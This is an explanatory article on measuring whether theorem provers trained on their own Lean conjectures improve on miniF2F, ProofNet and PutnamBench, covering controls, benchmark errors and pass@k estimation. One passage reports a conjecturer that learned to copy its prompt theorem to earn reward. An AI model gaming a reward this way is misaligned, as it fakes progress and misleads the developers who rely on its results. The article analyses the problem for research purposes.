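# Do self-generated conjectures make theorem provers better on human benchmarks? How the claim is measured

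## How a prover trains on problems it invents, and what a gain could mean

A neural theorem prover is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, one strict enough for a computer program to check every step. Such models need practice problems, and people have written far fewer formal theorem statements than a large training run can use up. Some systems therefore make their own. One model, the conjecturer, invents statements. Another, the prover, tries to prove them, and then trains on the proofs that pass the check. (A single model can play both roles.)

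*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes a system of this kind, the Self-play Theorem Prover. It reports the best scores of the time among models that write a whole proof in one go on three collections of human problems: miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which Dong and Ma co-wrote, describes a longer-running system, Self-Guided Self-Play. The idea is appealing because a prover that improves on problems it invents would not depend on people to write more. It is less clear what a higher score after such training establishes.

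### What Lean checks

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant. Here is a formal statement of an inequality that Dong and Ma took from LeanWorkbook, a collection of problems that software translated out of ordinary mathematical prose. The name and the layout of the hypotheses are simplified:

```
theorem square_bound (x : ℝ) (h0 : 0 ≤ x) (h1 : x ≤ 1) :
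    1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2
```

The variable `x`, a real number, comes after the name, followed by two hypotheses, `h0` and `h1`, which together put x between 0 and 1. The claim follows the last colon. A formal proof is code attached to the statement. Here the single line `by nlinarith [h0]` is enough. It gives an automatic procedure for inequalities the fact that x is not negative, which is sufficient because the right-hand side expands to 1 + 2x + x².

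`nlinarith` is a tactic, a command that constructs a proof. According to the Lean reference manual, tactics produce fully explicit proofs, and a small program called the kernel does nothing except check them. A buggy tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, so anyone who reports scores has to reject proofs that use it. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) counts an attempt as correct only if it compiles without errors, leaves no goal unproved and contains the target statement verbatim. The last condition stops a model from proving an easier theorem instead.

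Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof is valid. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs separates this from the question of what the theorem statement means, which people have to judge. An accepted proof also doesn't show that the statement was worth proving. Lean will accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, a proof of any claim about a number that is both below 0 and above 1 (because contradictory hypotheses imply everything), or a proof of a theorem that merely renames the variables in one it has already checked. *CompassPlay* (2026) contains a real case of such copying. Under one experimental reward, the conjecturer learned to reproduce the theorem in its prompt, and by round 75 near-copies made up 96% of the conjectures eligible for reward. Each of those had at least one valid proof.

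### Expert iteration, and why it stalls

The usual way to train a prover on statements with no known proofs is expert iteration, which needs no conjecturer. The prover attempts a fixed set of statements many times, Lean checks the attempts, the model trains on the correct ones, and the cycle repeats. In *Goedel-Prover* (2025), an existing prover first attempts 16 proofs of each statement. If any pass, one of them goes into the training set. The base model then trains on the accumulated proofs, and the resulting prover attempts the proofs in the next round.

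Training on generated problems can work well. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) generated 5,600 inequalities, 800 at each of seven grades of difficulty, and ran two procedures on them. Repeated sampling from an unchanging model proved none of the hardest inequalities. Expert iteration proved six, although the model had been given no example proofs at that level. Success on easier inequalities apparently helped the model prove a few of the hardest ones.

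The trouble starts when there is nothing left within reach. Write *p* for the probability that one attempt at a statement yields a correct proof. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) uses the term success rate for this quantity. Nobody observes *p* directly. What a training run produces is the pass rate, the share of sampled proofs that Lean accepts, which estimates *p*. If attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them include at least one success is

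$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If *p* is one in a thousand, the model will prove about 3% of such statements in 32 attempts each. The computer time used on the other 97% produces no training signal, because the model does not train on failed proofs.

Real runs end up in this regime. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) reports that its expert iteration used roughly 21,364 CPU days and that 98.5% of the search effort yielded no proof. Dong and Ma examined a checkpoint of their own model, which worked in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and had proved 11.4% of its training statements. They sampled 2.5 million proofs for the roughly 79,000 statements that remained, and 131 were correct, about one in 19,000. Retraining on 131 extra proofs changes a model very little. *OptProver* (2026) shows the resulting pattern, with a large gain in the first round of expert iteration and a smaller one in every later round.

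Some of the stall occurs because some statements are false as formalized, so no amount of training will help the system prove them. Dong and Ma examined 20 randomly chosen LeanWorkbook statements that their system had failed to prove in Lean and judged only 7 to be provable. The rest were false, often because the formal version omitted an assumption that was implicit in the original problem.

Polu and colleagues had already identified what was missing. A program learning chess or Go by self-play always faces an opponent of its own strength, but a prover is given a list of statements, and when one is too hard, nothing in the set-up supplies an easier one to try first. They added statements of varied difficulty, some from a hand-written generator and some formalized by hand. A conjecturer automates the supply of these extra statements.

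### One round of the loop

The details differ between systems, but a round goes roughly as follows. The conjecturer receives an existing statement, the seed. Suppose it is the inequality above, 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)². The conjecturer writes a new statement in response. One that Dong and Ma's model actually produced from this seed is

$$(1+x)^{2n} \ge 1+x^n \quad\text{for } 0\le x\le 1 \text{ and every integer } n\ge 1,$$

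which is harder than the seed but yields to a similar method, expanding a power of a binomial. The prover then samples a batch of proofs, say 32, and Lean checks each one. Accepted proofs go into the prover's training data, usually alongside proofs of ordinary statements from the fixed training set. Finally the conjecturer gets a reward that depends on the pass rate, and trains to write more statements of the kind that earned it. The next round begins with both roles slightly changed.

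The source of the seed is a design choice. Dong and Ma start from statements the prover has already proved. Bailey and colleagues start from a target statement, one the system is trying to prove but hasn't yet, and prompt the conjecturer for a related but simpler statement.

The reward aims at statements the prover can only just manage. In a common form, which *CompassPlay* sets out, a conjecture with pass rate *s* earns 1 − *s* when *s* lies strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing otherwise. Dong and Ma use a cut-off instead: a conjecture is a candidate for the conjecturer's training data only if its pass rate is above 0 and at most 1/4. Three conjectures with 32 sampled proofs each would fare like this:

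| Accepted proofs | Pass rate | Reward 1 − *s* | Cut-off in Dong and Ma | Use to the prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0 | 0 | fails | no proofs to train on |
| 3 of 32 | 0.09 | 0.91 | passes | three proofs of something it usually gets wrong |
| 30 of 32 | 0.94 | 0.06 | fails | thirty proofs, which the system drops as too easy |

Bailey and colleagues also use 1 − *s*, but they give zero to the easiest 30% of each batch, so the 30-of-32 conjecture would probably get zero. They then multiply the result by a language model's score for relevance and clarity.

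A zero in the table can mean that the conjecture is false, that it is true but far too hard, or that it is true and the prover was unlucky. If the prover has a 2% chance of proving a conjecture on each attempt, it fails all 32 attempts about half the time. With 8 attempts, the number Bailey and colleagues use, it fails them all about 85% of the time. The reward is therefore a noisy measure of difficulty, particularly for hard conjectures, where the most interesting ones should be.

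Self-generated conjectures do supply the missing training signal. In Dong and Ma's training, the prover succeeded on at least 47% of the conjectures. At the stalled checkpoint, the comparable share of statements proved was under 0.2%, since 131 correct proofs can cover at most 131 of the 79,000 statements. The loop therefore produces many proofs that are new to the prover and not trivial for it.

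But a reward of this kind does not depend on what the conjecture is about. *CompassPlay* argues that two tasks with the same success rate can exercise different skills and so be of different value for training. A conjecturer can lower the pass rate by using a deeper idea or by adding clauses until the statement is convoluted, and the reward 1 − *s* does not distinguish between the two. When Bailey and colleagues removed the relevance score, their conjecturer drifted towards cluttered statements.

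### The effect in question

The claim under examination is that conjectures raise scores on a held-out benchmark, a set of problems that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. The standard score is pass@*k*, the share of benchmark problems for which at least one of *k* sampled proofs is correct. (The pass rate describes one statement, while pass@*k* describes a whole set of them.) The effect of the conjectures is then a difference between two training runs:

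$$\Delta = \text{pass@}k\,(\text{with conjectures}) - \text{pass@}k\,(\text{without conjectures}).$$

Both runs start from the same base model, use the same amount of computation and are tested on the benchmark with the same *k*. The run without conjectures is the matched control.

Comparing a conjecturing prover with an earlier version of itself can't show how much the conjectures helped, because provers also improve without them. Polu and colleagues ran expert iteration on statements that already had human proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Their prover's score on the miniF2F test set, with one attempt per problem, rose from 25.9% to 27.2%.

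The cumulative solve rate, which papers on this subject tend to feature most prominently, also differs from Δ. It is the share of *training* statements the system proves at least once during the run. Dong and Ma compared their system's rate with that of plain expert iteration at the same sampling budget. Their system sampled 32 proofs for each unproved statement and each conjecture, with no more conjectures than unproved statements, while expert iteration sampled 64 for each statement. Bailey and colleagues and *CompassPlay* also report cumulative solve rates, on a shared set of 3,323 targets. These are legitimate results about how to solve a given list of problems, but they don't determine Δ, because a conjecture that helps the system prove one particular target may not help with a contest problem it has never seen.

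### Five explanations of a gain

Suppose somebody measures Δ and gets three percentage points. At least five things could have produced them, alone or in combination.

The hoped-for explanation of a gain is that the conjectures give the prover useful mathematical practice. For example, the prover might learn from the conjecture about (1 + x)²ⁿ how to handle a general exponent, then use that technique on problems written by people. If so, the content of the conjectures matters, and replacing them with an equal number of provable but pointless statements should remove most of the gain.

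The least interesting alternative explanation for a gain is that the prover had more training data or computation of any kind. Giving both runs equal computation doesn't rule out the effect of more data, because the control uses much of its computation on failed attempts and ends up with fewer accepted proofs to train on. The conjecturing run could do better merely because it had more Lean code to learn from, and a few thousand more ordinary textbook exercises might have helped just as much. Polu and colleagues' gain from mathlib shows why this is possible. Their model had generated more than 90% of the training data by the last round, but only from existing statements.

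Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems, or close variants of them, in anything the model trained on. The runs with and without conjectures share a base model, so the effect of whatever that model had already memorized should largely cancel when one run's score is subtracted from the other's. But if the conjecturer reproduces a partly memorized benchmark problem as a "conjecture", the prover trains on a test problem only in the run with conjectures, which can undo the cancellation.

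Steering is subtler. It means aiming the practice at statements from the same source as the benchmark, without necessarily using any test problem. Polu and colleagues openly targeted miniF2F by formalizing 327 exercises, mostly from textbooks for contest students, and checked that none of them appeared in the benchmark. With these exercises and the synthetic inequalities added to the mathlib statements, the miniF2F test score at one attempt rose from 27.2% to 29.6%, while the score on mathlib's own validation statements fell from 62.6% to 61.7%. Such preparation is legitimate, but a gain on one benchmark with no gain elsewhere is weaker evidence that the prover has become better at mathematics in general.

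A small gain could also be due to chance. The miniF2F test set has 244 problems, so three percentage points amount to about seven of them. Results also vary between training runs, because different random seeds produce different models even when the settings are identical. In the coding experiments of *CompassPlay*, three runs of the same method had a standard deviation of 3.8 points on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems in ordinary language. The variation may well be different for Lean provers, but if it is similarly large, comparing one run with one control cannot establish a three-point effect.

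## The three human benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench

A gain of three percentage points means solving about seven more problems on miniF2F, about six more on ProofNet and about twenty more on PutnamBench. What we can conclude about a prover from that gain depends on what those problems require. It also depends on which version of the benchmark the developers used, because researchers and companies have changed hundreds of the formal statements since the benchmarks first appeared.

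### miniF2F

*miniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) provides 488 formal statements for testing provers in different proof assistants on the same problems. It splits them randomly into validation and test sets of 244 each, balanced by type and difficulty.

Its makers describe miniF2F as Olympiad-level, but most of it is easier than that. Of the 244 test problems, 130 come from MATH, a collection of school-level problems in ordinary language, graded from 1 to 5. Another 60 come from two American school contests, the AMC and the AIME, and 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other 34 are exercises in algebra, number theory and induction. There is little geometry or combinatorics, because both are hard to formalize. A typical short example is:

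```
theorem algebra_sqineq_2unitcircatblt1 (a b : ℝ)
    (h₀ : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1
```

The square of a − b is not negative, so 2ab is at most a² + b², which is 2. In Lean, one call to `nlinarith` is enough if the prover supplies the right squares as hints.

This is very close to the LeanWorkbook inequality that Dong and Ma's conjecturer used as a seed, and the same tactic proves both. A gain on miniF2F therefore shows that the prover has improved at short arguments in elementary algebra and number theory. The gain is real, but it is the easiest kind of transfer to get, since the prover practises on roughly the same kind of problem.

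Some of the problems can also be solved without any learning. Zheng and colleagues ran a simple search through a fixed list of tactics, with no language model, which proved 44 of the 244 test problems (18%). Their trained model, GPT-f, proved 24.6% with one attempt per problem.

### ProofNet

*ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) contains 371 formalized problems. Nearly all are exercises from undergraduate textbooks, including Rudin's *Principles of Mathematical Analysis*, Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*, Dummit and Foote's *Abstract Algebra* and Munkres' *Topology*. It also includes some Putnam problems. Developers now use 185 of the problems for validation and 186 for testing.

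The selection rules matter here. Azerbayev and colleagues left out exercises whose answer is an unknown quantity, and they avoided statements that were already in mathlib or likely to enter it. As a result, most ProofNet problems apply a general theorem to a particular case. One of them, slightly simplified and moved from the older Lean 3 of the original into Lean 4, is:

```
theorem order_312 (G : Type) [Group G]
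    (h : Nat.card G = 312) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, ∃ P : Sylow p G, (P : Subgroup G).Normal
```

In English, the exercise is to prove that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* dividing 312. (A Sylow *p*-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup in which the order of every element is a power of *p*.) The textbook argument is a few lines of counting. To write it in Lean, a prover has to use mathlib's definition of Sylow subgroups and cite by name the theorems mathlib contains about their number.

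Even stating such problems in Lean requires knowing its library, mathlib. Azerbayev and colleagues had Codex, an OpenAI model, translate exercises into Lean, and only 13.4% of its translations were correct. For an exercise on orthogonal complements, Codex declared an ordinary vector space, which has no inner product and therefore no notion of orthogonality. The exercise needs an inner product space, which mathlib defines only over the real or complex numbers.

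More practice at inequalities does not obviously help with ProofNet's problems. So a gain on ProofNet from a conjecturer that started from contest problems would be stronger evidence of general improvement than an equal gain on miniF2F.

### PutnamBench

The Putnam competition is a mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 640 of its problems, formalized by hand in the proof assistants Lean 4 and Isabelle, and many of them also in Coq. The largest subjects are algebra (253 problems), analysis (226) and number theory (107), and some problems count towards more than one subject.

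GPT-4, with ten attempts at each of the 640, proved only one problem in Lean. It dates from 1988 and, with its parts slightly rearranged, is:

```
theorem putnam_1988_b1 (a b : ℤ) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
    a * b = 1 + x * y + y * z + z * x
```

The trick is to choose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, which makes the right-hand side equal to ab. Most PutnamBench problems are much harder. Many require contest-style ingenuity and use definitions from undergraduate courses, so a prover needs the skills that miniF2F tests and some of those that ProofNet tests. A gain on PutnamBench is therefore impressive, but hard to attribute to either kind of skill.

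About 60% of Putnam problems require contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. For such problems, miniF2F includes the answer in the theorem statement. PutnamBench, by Tsoukalas and colleagues, puts it in a separate definition, so developers can either give it to the prover or make the prover find it. Finding the answer can be most of the work, so two PutnamBench scores are comparable only if both provers were given the answers or both had to find them.

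The set has also grown, from 640 Lean problems in the original paper to 644 when Dong and Ma tested STP. *Aleph prover* (2026), Logical Intelligence's account of its own proving agent, gives 672, up from 660 at the time of an earlier Aleph run that the company also described.

### Faulty statements and corrected versions

A bad translation into Lean can make a statement false, and so impossible to prove, or make it easier than the original problem, which can inflate provers' scores. miniF2F contains many errors of both kinds.

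Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 problems by hand and changed more than 300 of the Lean statements. They found 16 that were unprovable, 13 of them in the test set. One involves a real number *r* with

$$r^{1/3}+\frac{1}{r^{1/3}}=3,$$

and the claim is that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. With ordinary cube roots this is correct. But mathlib's power function does not give a negative number its ordinary cube root. It uses the real part of a complex cube root, which comes out as half the cube root of |r|, with a positive sign. Take r ≈ −0.446. The cube root of 0.446 is about 0.764, so Lean assigns r^(1/3) the value 0.382. Its reciprocal is 2.618, the two add up to 3, and the hypothesis holds. The claim fails, because r³ + 1/r³ is negative. Ospanov and colleagues wrote a formal proof that the original statement has a counterexample.

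Thirteen unprovable problems put a ceiling of 231 out of 244, or 94.7%, on any honest score on the original test set.

Errors that help provers are more common. Ospanov and colleagues labelled 40 test statements "simplified" and 45 "excessively simplified". These statements typically omit part of the problem or add a hypothesis that makes the proof easier. In one problem, the infinitely nested root √(x + √(x + …)) equals 9 and the task is to find x. The original Lean version required only 9 = √(x + 9), while the corrected one requires x = 72. When they restored the 45 excessively simplified problems, the share that Goedel-Prover-V2 could prove fell from 93% to 80%. For DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an older model, it fell from 47% to 22%.

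They published two corrected versions. In v2s, the statement still includes the answer. In v2c, the contest problems appear as contestants saw them, with the multiple-choice options restored and no answer supplied. The scores below are pass@32 on the test set.

| Prover | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0 | 41.0 | 38.1 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2 | 48.4 | 46.3 |
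| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0 | 74.2 | 72.5 |

The ranking is the same throughout, but the gaps change. Kimina-Prover's lead over Goedel-Prover-SFT grows from 7.0 points on the original to 10.6 on v2s, while Goedel-Prover-V2's lead over DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B shrinks from 8.6 to 6.1. The runs with and without conjectures need to be tested on the same version, but even then Δ could be a few points larger or smaller on another version.

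PutnamBench has also been corrected, partly as a result of attempts to solve it. Logical Intelligence reports that in a run early in 2026, Aleph found counterexamples to 15 of the formal statements and proposed repairs, which the PutnamBench team checked. The company's account of its August run gives a total of 28 corrected problems, about 4% of the set, all now in the official dataset. Although Aleph could compare the formal statements with the English problems, this kind of search is better at finding false statements than ones that are too easy, because a statement that is too easy can still be proved.

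The ProofNet exercise on groups of order 312 is easier in Lean than in English. The English version asks for a proof that such a group has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing the order of the group, but the Lean version that Azerbayev and colleagues printed omits the condition that p divides the order. A prover can therefore choose p = 5. Since 5 does not divide 312, the Sylow 5-subgroup is trivial, and the trivial subgroup is normal in every group, so the proof needs no counting. Current provers work in Lean 4, so they are tested on translations of the original ProofNet statements, and an error like this one remains unless the translator noticed it.

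Scores from different versions of a benchmark can't be compared, even when the versions share a name. The same Goedel-Prover-V2 model scores 7.8 points lower on miniF2F-v2s than on the original miniF2F. If a developer tested an equally good prover on the original but took Goedel-Prover-V2's score from v2s, the new prover would appear 7.8 points better. It is also easy to lose track of the version. Zheng and colleagues froze version 1 of miniF2F but allowed for later fixes, and the Kimina-Prover team had repaired five unprovable statements before Ospanov and colleagues began their work. Lean and mathlib change as well, so a proof that compiles under one release may fail under another. Ospanov and colleagues ran most of their provers under Lean 4.9 but Kimina-Prover under 4.17.

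### Scores in 2026

A prover's score now depends about as much on how it uses its attempts as on which prover it is. A single-pass prover writes a complete proof and cannot revise it. Other systems use Lean's error messages to repair the proof, sometimes with a tool that searches the library, and the whole sequence counts as one attempt.

David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OProver*, tested their 32-billion-parameter model, OProver-32B, with and without proof repair and a database of similar proofs. With both, it scores 93.3% on miniF2F at pass@32. Each of those 32 samples is a series of attempts, in which the model sees the compiler's error messages for its last proof and similar proofs from the database. Without either, it scores 87.9%.

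In *daVinci-Prover*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a workspace with files, Lean and a search tool, and up to 30 interactions per attempt. They allowed only 8 attempts per problem, but each can use far more computation than a single-pass proof.

| System | Attempts | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 32, single-pass | 82.4 | 30.5 | 3.3 | *OProver* |
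| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 32, single-pass | 85.8 | 22.0 | 5.0 | *OProver* |
| OProver-32B, no repairs or database | 32, single-pass | 87.9 | 24.7 | 5.9 | *OProver* |
| OProver-32B, complete | 32, with repairs | 93.3 | 33.2 | 11.3 | *OProver* |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained by Zhu and colleagues | 8, agent | 94.3 | 53.8 | 26.5 | Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8, agent | 95.9 | 56.5 | 39.7 | Zhu and colleagues |
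| Aleph | agent, large budget | – | – | 100 | Logical Intelligence |

(The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 figures are second-hand: the OProver team copied them from earlier work.)

For OProver-32B, repairs and retrieval at test time add 5.4 points on miniF2F and 8.5 on ProofNet, and nearly double the PutnamBench score, with no further training. A gain can therefore be attributed to conjectures only if the runs with and without them use the same test-time procedure.

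The ranking of the single-pass provers changes with the benchmark. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B beats the much larger DeepSeek model by 3.4 points on miniF2F but trails it by 8.5 points on ProofNet. So a higher miniF2F score does not guarantee that a prover is better at undergraduate mathematics or at using mathlib.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 95.9% on miniF2F means it proved 234 problems. That is three more than are provable in the original test set, if Ospanov and colleagues counted correctly, so Zhu and colleagues presumably used a corrected copy. Lower scores also differ between papers. *OProver* reports 79.4% on miniF2F for the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2, while Ospanov and colleagues measured 82.0% for what appears to be the same model, also at pass@32. This 2.6-point gap is a concern because the effect of self-generated conjectures may be no larger.

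Aleph is in a different category because it is a layer of software that divides a problem into lemmas and sends them to other companies' models. Using GPT-5.2, it proved 668 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, a result that Logical Intelligence dates to January 2026. It completed the set in August. The company reports averages of about $74, six hours and 2,500 calls to Lean per problem. It raised the budget in stages for problems that resisted, and the most expensive one cost $1,469. These figures are the company's own, though it says that it submitted the proofs to the PutnamBench team for verification. A 100% score at that price is very weak evidence of what a 7-billion-parameter model can do in 32 tries.

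### What a nearly solved benchmark cannot detect

OProver-32B fails on about 16 of miniF2F's 244 test problems. If the OProver team used the original statements, 13 of those failures were unavoidable, and such a prover could gain at most about 1.4 points by solving the other three or so. On a fully corrected copy, it could gain up to 6.7 points, but the remaining problems would still be unrepresentative of the benchmark. Ospanov and colleagues found that many failures on v2c are Olympiad problems, so a gain near the top of the scale depends on a few of these rather than on the school algebra that makes up most of the set.

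There is a less obvious loss of sensitivity in pass@*k* itself, because the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts levels off as *p* grows. Suppose training on conjectures doubles *p* on every problem:

| *p* before | *p* after | Chance in 32 attempts, before | Chance in 32 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 48% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 3% | 6% |
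| 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.03% | 0.06% |

Only the second row would change the score much. When a benchmark is nearly solved, most of its problems are in the first row, and a prover can become twice as reliable on them without visibly changing its pass@32 score. Reporting pass@1 as well would show the improvement, since the score on those problems would rise from 20% to 40%.

PutnamBench has the opposite problem of being too hard for small provers. In the OProver team's tests, the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 0.7%, or about five problems. Nearly all the other problems are presumably in the bottom rows, where even doubling *p* rarely produces a new proof.

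Whether a benchmark is too easy or too hard thus depends on the prover and its budget. Single-pass models of 7 or 8 billion parameters still have some room to improve on miniF2F. The best of them in the same tests, the 8-billion-parameter OProver without repairs or database, scores 86.2%. ProofNet is more sensitive for single-pass provers of every size in the table, which score between 22% and 31% on it, but it has only 186 test problems and the highest achievable score is uncertain. Ospanov and colleagues supply a formal proof for every problem in their corrected miniF2F, and Aleph's run, if it stands, does the same for the current PutnamBench. The best ProofNet score in the table is 56.5%, and we can't tell from that score alone which of the unsolved exercises are too hard and which are false as stated.

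Even PutnamBench can now distinguish the strongest agents only by cost. The Lean project has started lean-eval, a public leaderboard of hard problems, most of which have known informal proofs. Anyone can submit new problems for later releases. Because the collection grows, it should take longer to saturate, but its scores, like PutnamBench's, will mean little without the release date.

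## What a fair comparison needs: controls, sampling budgets and error bars

When a prover that trained on its own conjectures outscores a control, the choice of control decides which rival explanations its developers can exclude. The table lists six candidates. ("Autoformalized" statements are machine translations into Lean, like those in LeanWorkbook.)

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
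|---|---|---|
| The base model with no further training | The base model was already this good | Any further training would have helped |
| The base model with many more attempts | The system found more proofs only because it tried more often | Any further training would have helped |
| Expert iteration with the same number of generated proofs | Ordinary training with as much sampling would have done as well | The conjectures merely supplied more accepted proofs |
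| Training on an equal number of human-written or autoformalized statements | Extra practice problems from any source would have done as well | The conjectures happen to resemble the test problems more closely |
| A frozen conjecturer, which writes conjectures but never trains | Training the conjecturer makes no difference | A trained conjecturer merely supplies more problems of the right difficulty |
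| Conjectures unrelated to any target | Any provable problems of the right difficulty would do | Related conjectures help by steering practice towards the source of the test |

None of these runs excludes contamination, which calls for a search of the training data, or chance, which calls for error bars.

### Running the controls properly

The base model's score is useful mainly for separating the effect of training from the effect of sampling. Dong and Ma started from the DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 family, which has one version from before reinforcement learning (training that rewards accepted proofs) and one from after it. They report that the earlier version scores 50.4% on miniF2F with 128 attempts per problem and 53.3% with 3,200, while the later version scores 54.9% with 3,200. Comparing the later version at 3,200 attempts with the earlier one at 128 would show a gain of 4.5 points, of which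 2.9 came from the extra attempts alone.

The most important control is expert iteration with the same number of generated proofs, and it is easy to run badly. Dong and Ma tried a plain version, which samples proofs only for statements it hasn't yet proved, and an improved one, which also keeps sampling for statements it has proved and trains on up to 16 proofs of each. The improved version did better, so a comparison with the plain version alone overstates the benefit of the conjectures. Their main Lean graph compares their system with only the plain version, but a graph in the appendix shows it ahead of both.

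Bailey and colleagues tried three training methods without conjectures, each at four learning rates, and used the best method as their control. They then trained the system with conjectures at the learning rate that worked best for the control, so any advantage from tuning went to the control.

One of their other comparisons is less convincing. They report that the conjecturing system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the control never proved. The control scores zero on this set by construction, as they acknowledge. But a second run of the control with a different random seed would probably prove a few of these targets, because some of the first run's failures were bad luck. The conjecturing run also had about 8 million model outputs, against 4 million for the control.

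Neither team reports a control run with an equal number of extra human-written or autoformalized statements, which would address the "more data" explanation. Matching the number of statements wouldn't be enough, because many autoformalized statements are false or far too hard and could yield far fewer accepted proofs than the conjectures do. A fair control would use statements with similar pass rates and train on as many accepted proofs, of about the same length. If the two runs then scored the same, self-generated conjectures would still be a valuable, easily produced source of exercises, but their content would offer no special advantage.

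Bailey and colleagues ran the last two controls. Their system did better with a frozen conjecturer than with no conjectures, but worse than with a trained conjecturer. It did no better with conjectures unrelated to any target than with none. Neither run used the judge that scores relevance and clarity, so the right comparison is the variant that trains its conjecturer without the judge, not the complete system. They scored all of these runs by cumulative solve rate, so the same controls could give different results on a held-out benchmark.

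### Counting the computation

A conjecturing system has costs that expert iteration doesn't. Some model has to write the conjectures, another may have to judge them, and Lean has to check the additional proofs. Here is what one unproved target costs in one round:

| | Dong and Ma | Bailey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at the target | 32 | 8 |
| Conjectures | up to 1 | 1 |
| Attempts at the conjecture | 32 | 8 |
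| Calls to the judge | 0 | 1 |
| Proofs for Lean to check | up to 64 | 16 |

Dong and Ma count only generated proofs and call the computation used for conjecturing negligible. That is reasonable for their system, which produced 241 million proofs and 3.6 million conjectures, or about 67 proofs per conjecture. With 8 attempts instead of 32, the overhead is larger. In the system of Bailey and colleagues, the conjecture and the judge's verdict are 2 of the 18 model outputs in the table, or 11%. Bailey and colleagues measure computation by the number of model outputs, which counts a one-line conjecture the same as a long proof. Counting tokens, the word fragments a model produces one at a time, would be more accurate.

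Checking proofs can take more computing time than generating them. The expert iteration behind *InternLM2.5-StepProver* used about 11 hours on ordinary processors (CPUs) for each hour on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs the model, so its 21,364 CPU days imply roughly 1,900 GPU days. Dong and Ma found in early tests that Lean took twice as long to check proofs as their model took to write them. They fixed this bottleneck by giving less weight in training to proofs that were slow to check. Two runs that generate the same number of proofs can therefore differ a lot in running time if one produces proofs that are slower to check. A control also needs the same weighting, because it changes what the prover learns to write.

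Training also takes compute. A conjecturing run has more accepted proofs to train on, and Bailey and colleagues' system has two models to update because its prover and conjecturer are separate. In Dong and Ma's runs, training used less than a quarter of the AI chip time, and generation used the rest.

What the two runs should have in common depends on the question. If the aim is to decide whether to build a conjecturer, total cost matters, and the control should get enough extra attempts to cost the same. Equal training data matters more for finding out whether conjectures teach mathematics. Developers could serve both purposes by publishing tokens for each role, GPU hours, CPU hours and the number of training steps. One-off work is harder to assign. Bailey and colleagues refined their judge's instructions during a long trial run, and trained the judge on 2,048 examples from a commercial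 model to make it follow the required format. Counting model outputs during the main run leaves out that work.

A fair comparison must also account for computation at test time. Dong and Ma cut off each proof at 1,024 tokens, whereas Bailey and colleagues allow sequences of up to 8,192, so pass@32 could use eight times as much computation in one system as in the other.

### Estimating pass@*k*

A better way to measure pass@8 than sampling exactly eight proofs of each problem is to sample a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate what fraction of all possible groups of *k* = 8 contain at least one correct proof. The result is less noisy, because a single set of eight could give a different score each time it is sampled.

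There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* proofs from *n*. Of these, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures. The estimate for one problem is therefore

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Take *n* = 32, *c* = 1 and *k* = 8. The fraction of groups that miss the one correct proof is C(31, 8)/C(32, 8) = 24/32, so the estimate is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. This makes sense, because a random group of 8 out of 32 includes any particular proof a quarter of the time.

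The counting formula is correct on average whenever the proofs are independent and *n* is at least *k*. Putting the pass rate, 1/32, straight into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives a lower value, 0.224. The curve of this second formula flattens as *p* rises, so errors in the estimate of *p* lower the result on average.

The estimate for a single problem is still very rough. One success in 32 attempts is compatible with a true success probability anywhere from about 0.1% to 16%. The average over a whole benchmark is much more precise.

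### Why the ranking can depend on *k*

On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 problems, prover A has a 90% chance per attempt of solving each of 50 problems and no chance on the rest. Prover B has a 50% chance on each of the same 50 and a 2% chance on each of 20 others. With one attempt per problem, A solves 45 on average and B solves about 25. With 32 attempts, A solves 50 and B solves nearly 60. Which prover counts as better depends on *k*, the number of attempts per problem, because A is more reliable on the problems it can solve but B can solve more of them.

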